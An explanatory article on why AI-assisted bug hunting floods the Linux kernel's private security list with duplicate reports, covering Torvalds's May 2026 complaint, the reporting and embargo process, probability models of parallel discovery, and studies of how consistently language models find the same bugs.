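# Why AI tools make Linux kernel security reports duplicate each other

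## How the kernel security list works and what Torvalds said about it

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It runs the hardware and shares it among all other programs. Its developers do most of their work in public, by email, but security bugs have long been an exception. Anyone who finds one can write to a private address, security@kernel.org, known as the security list. A small team there passes the report to the developers who can fix the bug. On 17 May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and still leads its development, wrote that the list had become almost unmanageable because so many people were using AI tools to search for bugs and reporting the same ones. The tools are mostly large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text and program code.

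Torvalds made the complaint in a routine announcement of a test version, Linux 7.1-rc4 ("rc" stands for release candidate). According to *Active kernel releases* on the kernel's download site, each new version begins with a two-week merge window, when major new features are added. About seven weeks of bug fixing follow, with weekly release candidates, usually seven in all. Torvalds had closed the merge window with *Linux 7.1-rc1* on 26 April, so rc4 fell in the middle of the testing period. Development looked "fairly normal" to him apart from the handling of security reports.

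### The message of 17 May

In the announcement, reprinted by the news site GamingOnLinux, Torvalds began by describing a "continued flood of AI reports" and "enormous duplication", which he attributed to different people "finding the same things with the same tools". He objected that the people on the list spent all their time forwarding reports to the right developers, or replying that someone had fixed the bug "a week/month ago" and pointing to the public discussion. He called this "entirely pointless churn". He did not say that the reports were false, and he gave no figures.

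Torvalds then argued that bugs found by AI tools are "pretty much by definition not secret", so handling them on a private list wastes everybody's time. He added that the private list makes the duplication worse because reporters cannot see each other's reports. He had proposed a rule to this effect on 6 May in *Documentation* (2026), a mailing-list thread with Willy Tarreau of the security team. The announcement pointed readers to new documentation in which Tarreau had written the idea into the kernel's reporting rules.

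Torvalds then told bug reporters that anyone who finds a bug with an AI tool should assume somebody else has found it too. He said those who want to be useful should read the documentation, write a patch (a proposed change to the code) and add "some real value" beyond the tool's output, instead of sending a "drive-by" report they don't understand. He did not ask them to stop using the tools, writing that "AI tools are great, but only if they actually help."

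The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, in the version that predates the new AI rules, says that a tested fix saves maintainers a lot of time even when it turns out to be the wrong one, because it helps them understand the bug. Asking for a patch may also reduce reports of bugs that have already been fixed, since a reporter has to open the current code to write one and will find that the bug is no longer there. It does much less to prevent duplicates when two people find the same bug on the same day, because both can write a patch.

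### Who reads the list

The security list dates from 2005. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who has worked on the security team since its creation, traces the list in his slides *Linux Kernel Security Demystified* (2023) to a question that a user named Steve Bergman asked on the kernel's public mailing list in January 2005. Bergman wanted to know how to report a possible vulnerability in a part of the kernel with no listed maintainer (a developer who reviews and accepts changes to that part). He noted that some people took the existing instructions to mean that they should write to Torvalds and release an attack program if they got no quick answer. Two months later, the developer Chris Wright submitted a patch that added a security contact.

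The team behind the address is a handful of core developers who have experience with security bugs and come from different major parts of the kernel, according to a notice from the news site LWN that LinuxBot reposted as *Kroah-Hartman* on the Linux.org forum. They act as individuals and may not tell even their employers what the list is discussing until the team has resolved it. Kroah-Hartman noted in 2023 that companies keep asking to join, but the team usually adds developers it often calls on, which saves a round of forwarding.

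The team responds to bug reports and does not search for bugs itself. In a later message in the *Documentation* thread, Tarreau described its role as triage, coordination and assistance to maintainers. Triage means reading a report, judging whether it is real and serious, and sending it to the right person. Much of this work was clerical well before AI tools arrived. In *Security*, a 2018 thread on a mailing list for kernel summit topics, one developer estimated that about half of all reports only needed forwarding to the right maintainer. The same developer said the list also exists to bring together core developers who can deal with serious bugs in code that affects everyone, where fixes are risky and complicated. The forwarding that Torvalds complained about in 2026 was therefore an old task that had grown, and it fell to the same people who are needed to handle the difficult bugs.

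### From report to merged fix

Reports need forwarding because the kernel is too large for anyone to know all of it. Version 6.5, which Kroah-Hartman used as an example in 2023, had nearly 37 million lines in 81,500 files, and developers were making about nine changes an hour. A report is of little use until it reaches the maintainer of the affected code.

Before May 2026, nearly all security bugs followed the same path. It starts with the reporter, who must supply the range of affected versions, a detailed description, the conditions under which the bug appears, and a reproducer, according to the kernel documentation. A reproducer is code or a set of steps that triggers the bug and so shows that it is real. The developers don't consider an issue a security bug if nobody can reproduce it, because they reason that nobody can exploit it either.

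The reporter then looks up the maintainers of the affected file, using a script in the kernel's source code that takes a file name and returns their names. The reporter writes to them directly, copies the security list, and keeps the report off public lists unless the bug is already public or trivial to discover. A wrong guess does little harm, since the developers trust all official maintainers with confidential reports. Only a reporter who still cannot identify the maintainer should write to the security list alone. The security team then triages the message and either forwards it or tells the reporter whom to contact. This step produces the forwarding work, most of which reporters can avoid by running the script.

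Once a report reaches the right developers, they usually ask the reporter questions. They also expect the reporter to test other versions, try out patches and discuss the findings, and they may drop the report if the reporter cannot do so. Maintainers seem to have handled their side of the process well at the start of 2026. In *Nice post!*, a comment on LWN, Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026) said that maintainers always respond quickly and give forwarded issues top priority, even when a report is of low importance. This is helpful when reports are few, but it also means that each unnecessary report can interrupt someone who will treat it as urgent.

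A finished fix goes into the mainline, Torvalds's own version of the code, and then into the stable releases that most users depend on, which are usually updated about once a week. The security team makes no announcement. According to Kroah-Hartman's slides, security fixes look like any other bug fix, and many are found to be security-related only years later. The report and the discussion around it stay confidential permanently.

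### Embargoes and the two other lists

Once a fix exists, the developers may hold it under an embargo, an agreed period during which the bug stays private. Embargoes are part of coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling developers about a bug first and publishing it on an agreed date, so that defenders have a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The kernel team prefers to release fixes at once. It will wait up to seven days if the reporter or an affected party asks, or exceptionally up to fourteen for a critical bug, but only to allow for the logistics of testing and large-scale rollouts.

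Distributions handle most of those rollouts. These are projects and companies, such as Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu, that package the kernel with other software. They have their own private list, linux-distros, which Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* describes. A third list, oss-security, is public. Under the charter in Openwall's *oss security*, anyone may subscribe, post or read the archive, although moderators check newcomers' messages.

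| List | Who reads it | What belongs there | Longest embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| security@kernel.org | A handful of kernel developers | Kernel security bugs that need a fix | 7 days, exceptionally 14, once a fix exists |
| linux-distros | Representatives of twenty distributions and vendors | Bugs of medium or high severity that are not yet public | 14 days from the first message |
| oss-security | Anyone | Bugs that are public or about to be | None |

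The two private lists count their embargo periods from different points. If a reporter wrote to both on the same day and the fix took twenty days, the kernel team's period would begin on day twenty, but the linux-distros period would end on day fourteen and the bug would become public with no fix available. For this reason, both sets of rules tell reporters to go to the kernel developers first and to contact linux-distros only when a fix is ready. After the embargo, the reporter must also post the details to oss-security, with enough information for people outside the private lists to fix the problem.

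Several years before the AI reports, some kernel developers already doubted that private advance notice was worth the trouble. Kroah-Hartman argued in 2023 that every early-notice list leaks and that people should treat its contents as public. He also estimated that more than 80 percent of the world's servers run kernels from non-commercial distributions, which limits what private arrangements between companies can achieve. Openwall's policy, by contrast, is to give distributions a few days' warning so that they can prepare updates before attackers can act.

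### What counts as a duplicate

A duplicate report describes a bug that someone else has already reported, whether or not a fix exists. Torvalds used the idea broadly in his message, without distinguishing between situations that have different causes.

One is parallel discovery, in which two or more people independently find the same unfixed bug at about the same time. On 30 April, Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on oss-security, that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Tarreau had given a similar account earlier that month, in a remark that Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog. Tarreau thought the tools might be slightly different, whereas Torvalds later wrote of "the same tools". In either case, a careful reporter could not have avoided the duplicate, because the first report was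 on a private list and the code still contained the bug.

A separate problem is that people report bugs that are already fixed, typically because they examined an old version of the code or took so long to write up the finding that the fix arrived first. This problem is not specific to AI. Before the kernel documentation had any rules on AI, it warned that "a significant part of reports" concerned bugs that developers had already fixed, and it told reporters to check at least that the code had not changed since the version they examined. The reply that Torvalds quoted, about a fix from a week or a month ago, answers this kind of report.

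A reporter can also send a second report of a bug that is under public discussion but not yet fixed, for instance while developers are reviewing a patch on an open mailing list. Searching the list archives will help in this case, but checking the latest code will not, since the bug is still there.

The boundaries depend partly on timing. If two people find a bug on the same afternoon, but one reports it that evening and the other ten days later, the team will probably receive the second report as a report of a fixed bug, even though both people found it independently. A simple count of duplicates may therefore understate how often people find the same bug independently, or overstate it if many of the reports come from people scanning old code.

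The private list explains some kinds of duplicates better than others. Torvalds's point that reporters cannot see each other's reports applies most directly to parallel discovery, where the second finder could have searched for the first report if it were public. It applies less well to his own example of a bug fixed a month earlier, because the fix is already in the public code. Privacy plays at most a secondary part there. The fix may not be marked as security-related and the report that prompted it stays confidential, so a search for a description of the bug could find nothing, but comparing the code would still show that the bug had been fixed. The private list does not explain duplicate reports of bugs under public discussion, since the information was open and the reporter did not look.

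## Why people using AI tools find the same bugs

Torvalds's argument depends mostly on parallel discovery. Jacob Bachmeyer gave the usual explanation for it in April 2026, in the oss-security thread where Kroah-Hartman confirmed that the kernel was receiving such duplicates. Bachmeyer told readers to expect two people who ask an LLM similar questions to get similar answers. Peter Gutmann replied that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave "at least some different stuff each time" it was asked the same thing.

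A tool can give different answers on most runs and still lead to duplicate reports when many people use it, because it takes only one other person reporting the same bug to create a duplicate.

### How often a finder has company

Suppose that N people search the kernel independently, and that each of them finds a particular bug with chance p. Consider someone who has found it. Each of the other N − 1 people misses the bug with chance 1 − p, so all of them miss it with chance (1 − p)^(N − 1). The finder therefore has company with chance

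1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)

With 100 searchers and p = 0.02, the chance that at least one other searcher finds the same bug is about 86 percent, even though each searcher misses it 98 times in 100. With p = 0.001, it is about 9 percent. The formula does not include the finder's own chance of success, so even a brilliant or lucky search is likely to produce a unique result only if the bug is hard for everybody else to find.

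Real code contains both easy and hard bugs. In an example with invented numbers, 100 people search code that has 1,000 bugs, of which 100 are easy to find (p = 0.02) and 900 are hard (p = 0.001). A report has a twin if someone else reports the same bug, and every report of a bug after the first is a surplus copy.

| Expected number | Easy bugs | Hard bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the code | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
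| Reports | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Different bugs among those reports | 86.7 | 85.7 | 172.4 |
| Reports with a twin | 172.9 | 8.5 | 181.4 |
| Surplus copies | 113.3 | 4.3 | 117.6 |

About 63 percent of the reports describe a bug that someone else also reported, and about 41 percent repeat an earlier report. If all 1,000 bugs had the same average chance of being found, 0.0029, the same people would still send 290 reports, but only about 25 percent would share a bug with another report and about 13 percent would repeat an earlier one.

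The difference arises because people mostly report the easy bugs, which make up a tenth of the bugs in the example but 69 percent of the reports. The average chance mainly describes hard bugs, most of which nobody reports.

The example also clarifies the claim that one AI discovery makes another likely. Before anyone has reported a bug, another searcher's chance of finding it is 0.29 percent on average. A report means the bug is probably easy to find, so the average chance rises to about 1.4 percent, nearly five times as high, even though the first discovery does not cause the second.

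Duplicates also grow faster than reports. With ten searchers instead of 100, the same code would yield 29 reports, and only about 12 percent of them would share a bug with another report. A tenfold increase in searchers therefore multiplies the total number of reports by ten, but the number that share a bug by more than fifty. Duplicates that were once rare could become common for a security team just because more people had started using the tools.

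### What repeated runs show

In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan measured the chance that a single run would find a particular bug in kernel code, and reported the result in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. (A CVE number is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability.) Heelan had already found a use-after-free bug by hand in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the kernel, and wanted to see whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has already released. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it to look for this type of bug, and ran the same request 100 times.

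The model found the bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code instead, o3 found the bug only once in 100 runs, but the output of those runs also included a report of a similar bug that Heelan had not known about.

These chances are low, but they are high enough for a crowd to produce duplicates. If a bug turns up in 1 percent of runs and 100 people make one run each, someone who finds it has about a 63 percent chance that at least one other person found it too. Someone who makes ten runs has about a 57 percent chance of finding a bug that turns up in 8 percent of runs. Tarreau argued on oss-security in April 2026 that a researcher's determination matters more than the strength of the model, because anyone can run a small model several times and help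 it dig further. Heelan's figures probably overstate the chance for someone who doesn't know where to look, since o3 was given the right code and told which type of bug to look for. They also come from models that are now well out of date.

Models had less success in a newer test. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six bugs that public evidence linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had presented that April. They gave each of three other models the affected source file and three attempts at each bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, all on two of the bugs. A Claude model succeeded once; the paper labels it Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of the much older Opus 4. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, never succeeded. The models often settled early on other suspicious code in the same file. None of the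 nine attempts at the one Linux bug succeeded, even though its file has only 518 lines.

Nine failed attempts to find a bug are weak evidence that others won't report it too. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of finding the bug, all nine would fail 83 percent of the time. But if 100 people each made one such attempt, anyone who found the bug would have an 86 percent chance that at least one other person had found it too. Only a trial with hundreds of runs could show whether a group that large is likely to find a bug more than once.

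*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test from AISLE, a company that develops AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The researchers checked whether ten cheap models could find 95 published vulnerabilities that AISLE credits to its own system. Each model made four passes over the affected files, and the best model found 65. When the researchers also supplied a generated summary of the code's purpose and weak points, all ten models found the same 21 bugs and all ten missed another 11.

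The results were worse for C, the language of most of the kernel. The median model found 31 percent of the C vulnerabilities, and nine of the eleven vulnerabilities that every model missed were in C. *HoF-Bench* made the task easier by naming the files to examine, and the models may have seen some of these published bugs in training. Naming the files does resemble how some people search the kernel, though, because they point a tool at every file in turn.

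The best evidence for a mixture of easy and hard bugs comes from *PROBE*, in which Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran AI coding agents over 20 projects written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They repeated the search ten times with OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model and five times with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On average, 57 percent of one Luna run's findings also appeared in another Luna run, compared with 63 percent for Muse Spark. Two people who used the same tool in the same way on this code would therefore share more than half of their findings.

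The rest of the findings changed from run to run. A typical Luna run produced about 2,600 findings, but the ten runs together produced 7,472 different ones, and the last five runs added nearly 1,800 of those. Paina and colleagues tested whether every finding was equally likely to appear in a run, and the data clearly ruled this out. The data fit better with a stable core of recurring findings, which matches Bachmeyer's description, and a long tail of rare ones, which matches Gutmann's.

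Two studies found that repeated scans of the same code report some security bugs much more consistently than others. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image library for Python. Of the findings that the tool flagged more than once within a run, 73 percent appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8 percent of those it flagged only once. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), the security company Snyk tested Claude models on small JavaScript programs and compared the results with those of its own conventional scanner. Of the 158 model findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that the scanner did not report, 80 appeared in only one run.

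None of these studies measures the kernel as a whole. PROBE covers ordinary bugs in languages that prevent the memory errors common in C, and its projects have at most 200,000 lines each. The percentages may not apply to the kernel, but in every test some bugs were more likely to be found than others, and this is likely true of the kernel too.

### Tarreau's trial with a local model

Tarreau described a search of this kind on 8 May, while defending the proposal to treat AI-found bugs as public. Tarreau had asked a locally run LLM to look for a certain class of bug across all of the kernel's networking code, and it found one of the recently published bugs without any hint about it. Tarreau concluded that when an LLM finds a bug, this is "a good indication that someone else will find it".

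The trial shows that a person with a local model could find at least one bug that somebody else had already reported, without the model knowing in advance which file to open, but it does not show how likely this was. Tarreau did not name the model or say how many runs it took, how many false alarms it raised or how many published bugs of the same class it missed. Choosing the bug class also helped the model, particularly if recent reports had suggested that class. Whether someone else will find a bug that an LLM can find depends on how many people are searching and how likely each is to find it, and one success cannot establish either.

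Tarreau had been more cautious two days earlier. When Torvalds argued that bugs found with standard AI tools are by definition not secret, Tarreau answered that this was "only 99.9% true", because interaction with the tool counts a lot and "luck counts even more". Luck explains why one run finds a bug and the next does not, but if enough people use the tool, someone else will be lucky too. A skilled user's find can be hard to repeat, because the user may have given the tool an idea that nobody else will think of. Tarreau wanted to allow for such cases, but noted that most reporters believed they had done something exceptional when the duplicates showed they had not.

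Cost also matters, because it limits how many people can search for bugs. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for other large open-source projects, relayed an objection from colleagues that public LLM services are slow and expensive. They argued that calling an AI-found bug trivial to rediscover is therefore like saying that anyone can find any vulnerability with enough time and money. Greg Dahlman similarly distinguished a bug found with the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find.

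The distinction is sound, but cheap models have become quite capable. The same Qwen model was one of the ten in *HoF-Bench*, where it found about half of the 95 vulnerabilities. In *PROBE*, Paina and colleagues paid about $15 to search roughly 1.1 million lines once with Luna, and $1,185 for a search with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol model at high effort. At the same price per line, searching the kernel's 37 million lines once would cost roughly $500 with Luna and $40,000 with Sol. Many individuals could afford one Luna search. Those who can afford to search only part of the code will probably choose the parts that attackers can reach most easily, so they will again search the same files.

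### How alike different models are

Using a variety of tools reduces duplication only if it spreads people over more bugs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 50 of 100 searchers use a tool that can find a certain bug, but each of them has a 4 percent chance of finding it instead of 2 percent. If one of them finds the bug, the chance that at least one other person does too is still about 86 percent, because there are half as many others but each is twice as likely to succeed.

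Different models seem to find many of the same bugs. Paina and colleagues looked at bugs that the projects' maintainers later fixed. Other models found a bug 87 percent of the time if all nine Luna runs had found it, but only 5 percent of the time if none had. If the other models had found bugs at random within each type, at the same overall success rate, these figures would have been 12 to 17 percent. So a bug that is easy for one model to find is usually easy for the others.

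Within the same type of bug, Luna runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. The AI agents tended to report local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. Part of this gap may arise because maintainers fix what users complain about, whereas the agents mostly read code. The gap still suggests that the tools share tendencies of their own, and that public code alone is not enough to explain the duplicates, since the kernel's code was just as public before the flood began.

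Research on other tasks has also found similarities between models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions and found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often, even when both are wrong. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, has no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both missed.

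Two newer papers, both from 2026, show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rise and fall exactly together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

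Such tests exaggerate how similar the models would be when searching for bugs. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two models that both guess wrong would pick the same one a third of the time, whereas the kernel has thousands of places to look. In *HoF-Bench*, weaker models evidently found some bugs that the strongest, GPT-5.6 Luna, missed. Four passes with Luna found 65 vulnerabilities, while one pass each with Luna and three weaker models would find 68 on average.

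The research on shared errors also suggests that the security list can receive duplicate false reports. One of Snyk's test programs contained a function that looked like a database query but only printed its text and returned an empty list. In all 25 runs, across five configurations, Claude reported the function as vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. If many people send such a finding to a project without checking it, the maintainers receive the same false report many times.

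### Shared prompts and recent disclosures

People also copy each other's methods. At a security conference in early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to find several kernel vulnerabilities, including one dating from 2003. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), he used a simple script that went through the kernel's source files one at a time and asked the tool to look for a vulnerability in each. Anyone who heard the talk or read about it could do much the same.

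Carlini's script offers indirect evidence that AI-assisted searches converge on the same bugs. In *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, a write-up of the talk, Michael Lynch explains that the script moves from file to file to stop Claude Code from finding the same vulnerability over and over. This spreads one person's search across the code, but two people who run the same script will still ask the same question about the same files.

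Even before the kernel adopted its AI rules, its documentation reflected the idea that a repeatable method leads to repeated finds. It allowed reporters to treat a bug as public if it came from a widely available scanning tool that anyone could run again. Unlike those scanners, LLMs vary in their output, so the comparison is weaker for bugs they rarely find, but it largely holds for bugs they find consistently.

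Recent disclosures can draw people to the same code. On 29 April 2026, the security firm Theori published Copy Fail, a kernel bug that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. InfoQ (2026) reported that Theori's AI tool had found it in about an hour from a single prompt directed at the kernel's cryptography code. On 7 May, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a bug in the same broad class. In a Hacker News comment, john_strinlai quoted Kim as saying, "Copy Fail was the motivation for starting this research."

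Another researcher, who writes as _SiCk, found part of Dirty Frag by reading a public fix. _SiCk (2026) explained on oss-security that the fix had appeared in the networking developers' public code, and that another security researcher had publicly compared it with Copy Fail. _SiCk recognised the vulnerability from the fix and wrote an attack program for it. This was not strictly parallel discovery, because the fix revealed the bug, but it shows how quickly attention and public code can lead people to the same bug, whether or not they use AI.

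Events like these break the model's assumption that people search independently, and the effect can be large. Suppose, in another invented case, that 100 people each search once for a bug that nobody can normally find. One time in twenty, a recent disclosure or a popular prompt leads all of them to the right code, and each then has a 2 percent chance of finding the bug. Each person's average chance is only 0.1 percent. At that average, the independent model gave about a 9 percent chance that when one person finds the bug, at least one other does too. Here that chance is 86 percent, because anyone who finds the bug does so through the shared clue, which the other 99 people also have.

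Shared clues also help to explain the timing. According to the May 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation, several researchers using AI find the same bug at once, "often on the same day". A small group searching independently would rarely do this. If 100 people each have a 2 percent chance of finding a bug, spread evenly over 100 days, the chance that someone else finds it on the same day as a given finder is only about 2 percent. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 18 percent. Frequent same-day duplicates therefore suggest a very large number of searchers, bugs that are very easy to find, or something that sets many people searching at once. The release of a better model could also do this, because it gives all its users the same new ability at the same time.

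### Whether AI providers spread the findings

Kroah-Hartman proposed a more direct mechanism on 8 May, in the kernel-list discussion with Tarreau. He wrote that every modern LLM's output goes back into the model for later use, which makes the data "totally public". If this is right, one user's discovery could go into the model and make it more likely to report the same bug to the next user. Stanley had raised the same worry in April, in the opening message of the oss-security thread, and asked how long the process takes.

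The answers suggest that training takes far too long to explain duplicates that arrive within days. Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to enter a public model, though Stanley doubted that this is true of every service or will remain true. Dahlman also argued that training takes much longer than the 14-day maximum embargo on the distributions' private list, and thought providers were unlikely to share stored conversations between customers in the meantime. Some business contracts also promise that the provider will not train on a customer's data. Kroah-Hartman gave no evidence for a faster route.

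AI tools also find the same bugs when this route is closed. Paina and colleagues ran their searches in separate containers with no network access, and more than half of one run's findings still appeared in another. A local model like Tarreau's also does not learn from other people's conversations from one day to the next, if it cannot search the web.

Training on users' results therefore cannot explain why two people report a new bug on the same day. It could matter over a longer period, if someone finds a bug with an AI tool and keeps quiet about it, and a later model trained on that result leads other people to it. This is unlikely for bugs that reach the security list. The kernel's developers usually merge a fix within days, so the bug should be gone from the current code long before a model has learned from the first discovery.

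## How many duplicates have been counted

Reports to the security list stay confidential, so outsiders cannot count the duplicates. They have to rely on remarks by Tarreau and Kroah-Hartman, mostly from the spring of 2026. Only one remark gives a number of duplicates for a specific period, a week around the start of May.

### What the security team reported

According to Tarreau (2026), the list received two or three reports a week "maybe two years ago", then probably ten a week over the past year, and five to ten a day from the start of 2026. The latest rate is equivalent to 35 to 70 reports a week, roughly 12 to 35 times the rate of two years earlier.

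The reports also improved. Tarreau attributed the first increase to "AI slop", a common term for worthless AI output. By the spring of 2026 most reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to help. For the earlier period, Kroah-Hartman (2025), in a remark that LWN reprinted in *Quote of the week*, put the number of AI-hallucinated reports at about one a week, whereas Tarreau's figures imply seven or eight. The two may have had different months in mind, but these are rough estimates.

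Tarreau also wrote that the team was seeing duplicates every day, something that "never happened before". By this Tarreau meant parallel discovery.

Duplicates should grow roughly with the square of the number of reports, which makes such a sudden change less surprising. If 50 reports a week produce seven duplicates, then ten a week would produce about one duplicate a month, and two or three a week about one a year. The real number of earlier duplicates was probably even lower, because many of the earlier reports were worthless.

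On April 29, Clemens Lang of Red Hat told the oss-security list that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same issue within the embargo period. Kroah-Hartman's remark about duplicates on the kernel list was a reply to Lang the next day. Neither said how often duplicates occurred.

Tarreau gave the first figures while discussing the new reporting rules with Torvalds and others. On 6 May, Tarreau wrote that the number of duplicates had "exploded" over the previous few weeks, with up to three reports of one issue within two days. On 8 May, Tarreau wrote that the team had seen "about one duplicate every day" in the previous week, and that some bugs had two duplicates. Kroah-Hartman wrote in the same discussion that the team had seen so many that "it's not funny".

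Taken literally, Tarreau's remarks do not show much growth in duplicates between March and May, since the team was already seeing them daily in March. Either the early duplicates came less regularly than "daily" suggests, or most of the sharp increase had already happened by March.

### What one duplicate a day amounts to

If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day in early May, one duplicate a day means 10 to 20 percent of reports repeated an earlier one. Some other measures based on the same count are higher, because every duplicate involves at least two reports. The table assumes that each duplicate concerns a different bug.

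| Measure | At 5 reports a day | At 10 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that repeat an earlier one | 20% | 10% |
| Reports that share a bug with another report | 40% | 20% |
| Bugs that more than one person reported | 25% | 11% |

Since some bugs had two duplicates, the true values in the last two rows are probably a little lower.

One duplicate a day for a week makes about seven, which is too few to pin down the average. A list that averages anywhere from three to fourteen duplicates a week could easily get seven in one week. With 35 to 70 reports a week, that range is about 4 to 40 percent of reports.

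The number of reports may also have risen since the first account. Tarreau compared the flood of reports on 8 May to "taking a shower under the niagara falls" but did not update the earlier estimate. At 20 reports a day, one daily duplicate would be only 5 percent of the total.

A team that had rarely seen different people find the same bug independently would notice even 10 percent duplication. Still, 10 to 20 percent seems modest compared with the "enormous duplication" that Torvalds described on 17 May. He may have been exaggerating, and he was also talking about a wider group of reports.

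### What the figure leaves out

Tarreau's figure probably covers only parallel discovery, because that is what Tarreau meant by duplicates in the spring. The team gave no figure for reports of already fixed bugs, which Torvalds also complained about and which could raise the total a great deal. At eight reports a day, half would be repeats if three concerned bugs that were already fixed or under public discussion, in addition to the one Tarreau counted. This is plausible, since the documentation's older warning suggests that reports of fixed bugs were already common.

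The team may also overlook some duplicates. Two long AI-written reports can describe the same bug in different terms, and somebody has to understand both to notice. Tarreau mentioned that the team sometimes replies only that a report is too long to read and asks the sender to shorten and repost it. Until then, nobody can tell whether it repeats another report. Reports sent straight to a maintainer, without a copy to the security list, may not be counted.

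An average for the whole list can also hide large differences between parts of the kernel. Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in the abstract of *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a July keynote at a conference for networking developers, that networking was "taking the brunt" of the flood. If more people are searching networking code than other parts of the kernel, its maintainers are likely to see a larger share of duplicates than the list as a whole.

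Later accounts do not update the May figure. Kroah-Hartman's slides for a talk with the same title mention funding for a full-time developer to help the security list, but give no number of duplicates. A slide he released before the Kernel Recipes conference in September counts the published vulnerabilities in each kernel release rather than duplicates, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). The kernel's rules are still based on the assumption that several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered bug within a single day, as Rudra (2026) reported on 1 December in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*.

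The duplicate rate could have risen or fallen since May. In *Significant raise of reports*, an LWN comment from 31 March, rgmoore (2026) quotes Tarreau, who suspects that people are reporting bugs faster than developers write them, and so are clearing a long backlog. If that is right, the easy bugs should run out first and duplicates should become rarer. Better models would counteract this by making more of the remaining bugs easy to find.

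### Rediscovery before AI tools

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people found the same vulnerability before LLMs could help them. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 exploits (programs that attack a vulnerability) for flaws that had been unknown to the software's developers. It estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of such flaws within a year.

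The rates differ partly because the studies looked at different kinds of bugs. Herr, Schneier and Morris used vulnerabilities reported to the developers of popular software, where many researchers were searching and some earned rewards. Such a collection contains many bugs that are fairly easy to find. The RAND exploits came from a private group that had kept them secret and had good reason to prefer flaws that nobody else was likely to notice.

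The two studies also differed in how they detected a second discovery. A project's bug records can show that two people privately reported the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart relied largely on public information, so they would have missed any second discovery that another group kept secret. This lowers the RAND figure further.

The kernel's security list is closer to the first study's data, which also came from reports to developers. Under the assumptions above, more than one person reported 11 to 25 percent of the kernel bugs. This range includes the 15 to 20 percent that Herr, Schneier and Morris found, but they allowed a full year for the second discovery, while the kernel's duplicates arrive within days. For Android, they also measured shorter periods and found that 13.9 percent of vulnerabilities had a second discoverer within 60 days. People therefore seem to be finding the same kernel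 bugs much faster than they found the same browser and phone bugs before 2017, although the kernel estimate uses data from a single week.

### Other projects

Several other open-source projects have published figures on the flood of reports, but little about duplicates. Developers of DNS servers, the programs that translate internet names into addresses, presented their figures on the same day as Torvalds's message. According to *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), the developers of BIND, one of these servers, had triaged 130 outside reports so far that year, and fewer than 10 percent were valid reports of vulnerabilities. For PowerDNS, another server, the share was about 5 percent.

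BIND's developers at the Internet Systems Consortium had already warned users on 11 May to expect more frequent security updates. *AI時代におけるDNSサーバーの脆弱性対応* (島村, 2026) quotes their announcement, in which they said they were triaging reports at more than ten times the historic rate, including the results of their own LLM searches.

Špaček and colleagues list "independent re-discovery" as a risk of keeping LLM-found bugs under embargo, but do not say how often it had happened. Duplicates could be frequent despite the low share of valid reports, because a team might well count a second report of a real vulnerability as invalid, and many people could send the same false alarm. The figures are also hard to compare with Tarreau's statement that most kernel reports are correct, because a report can describe a real bug that is not a vulnerability.

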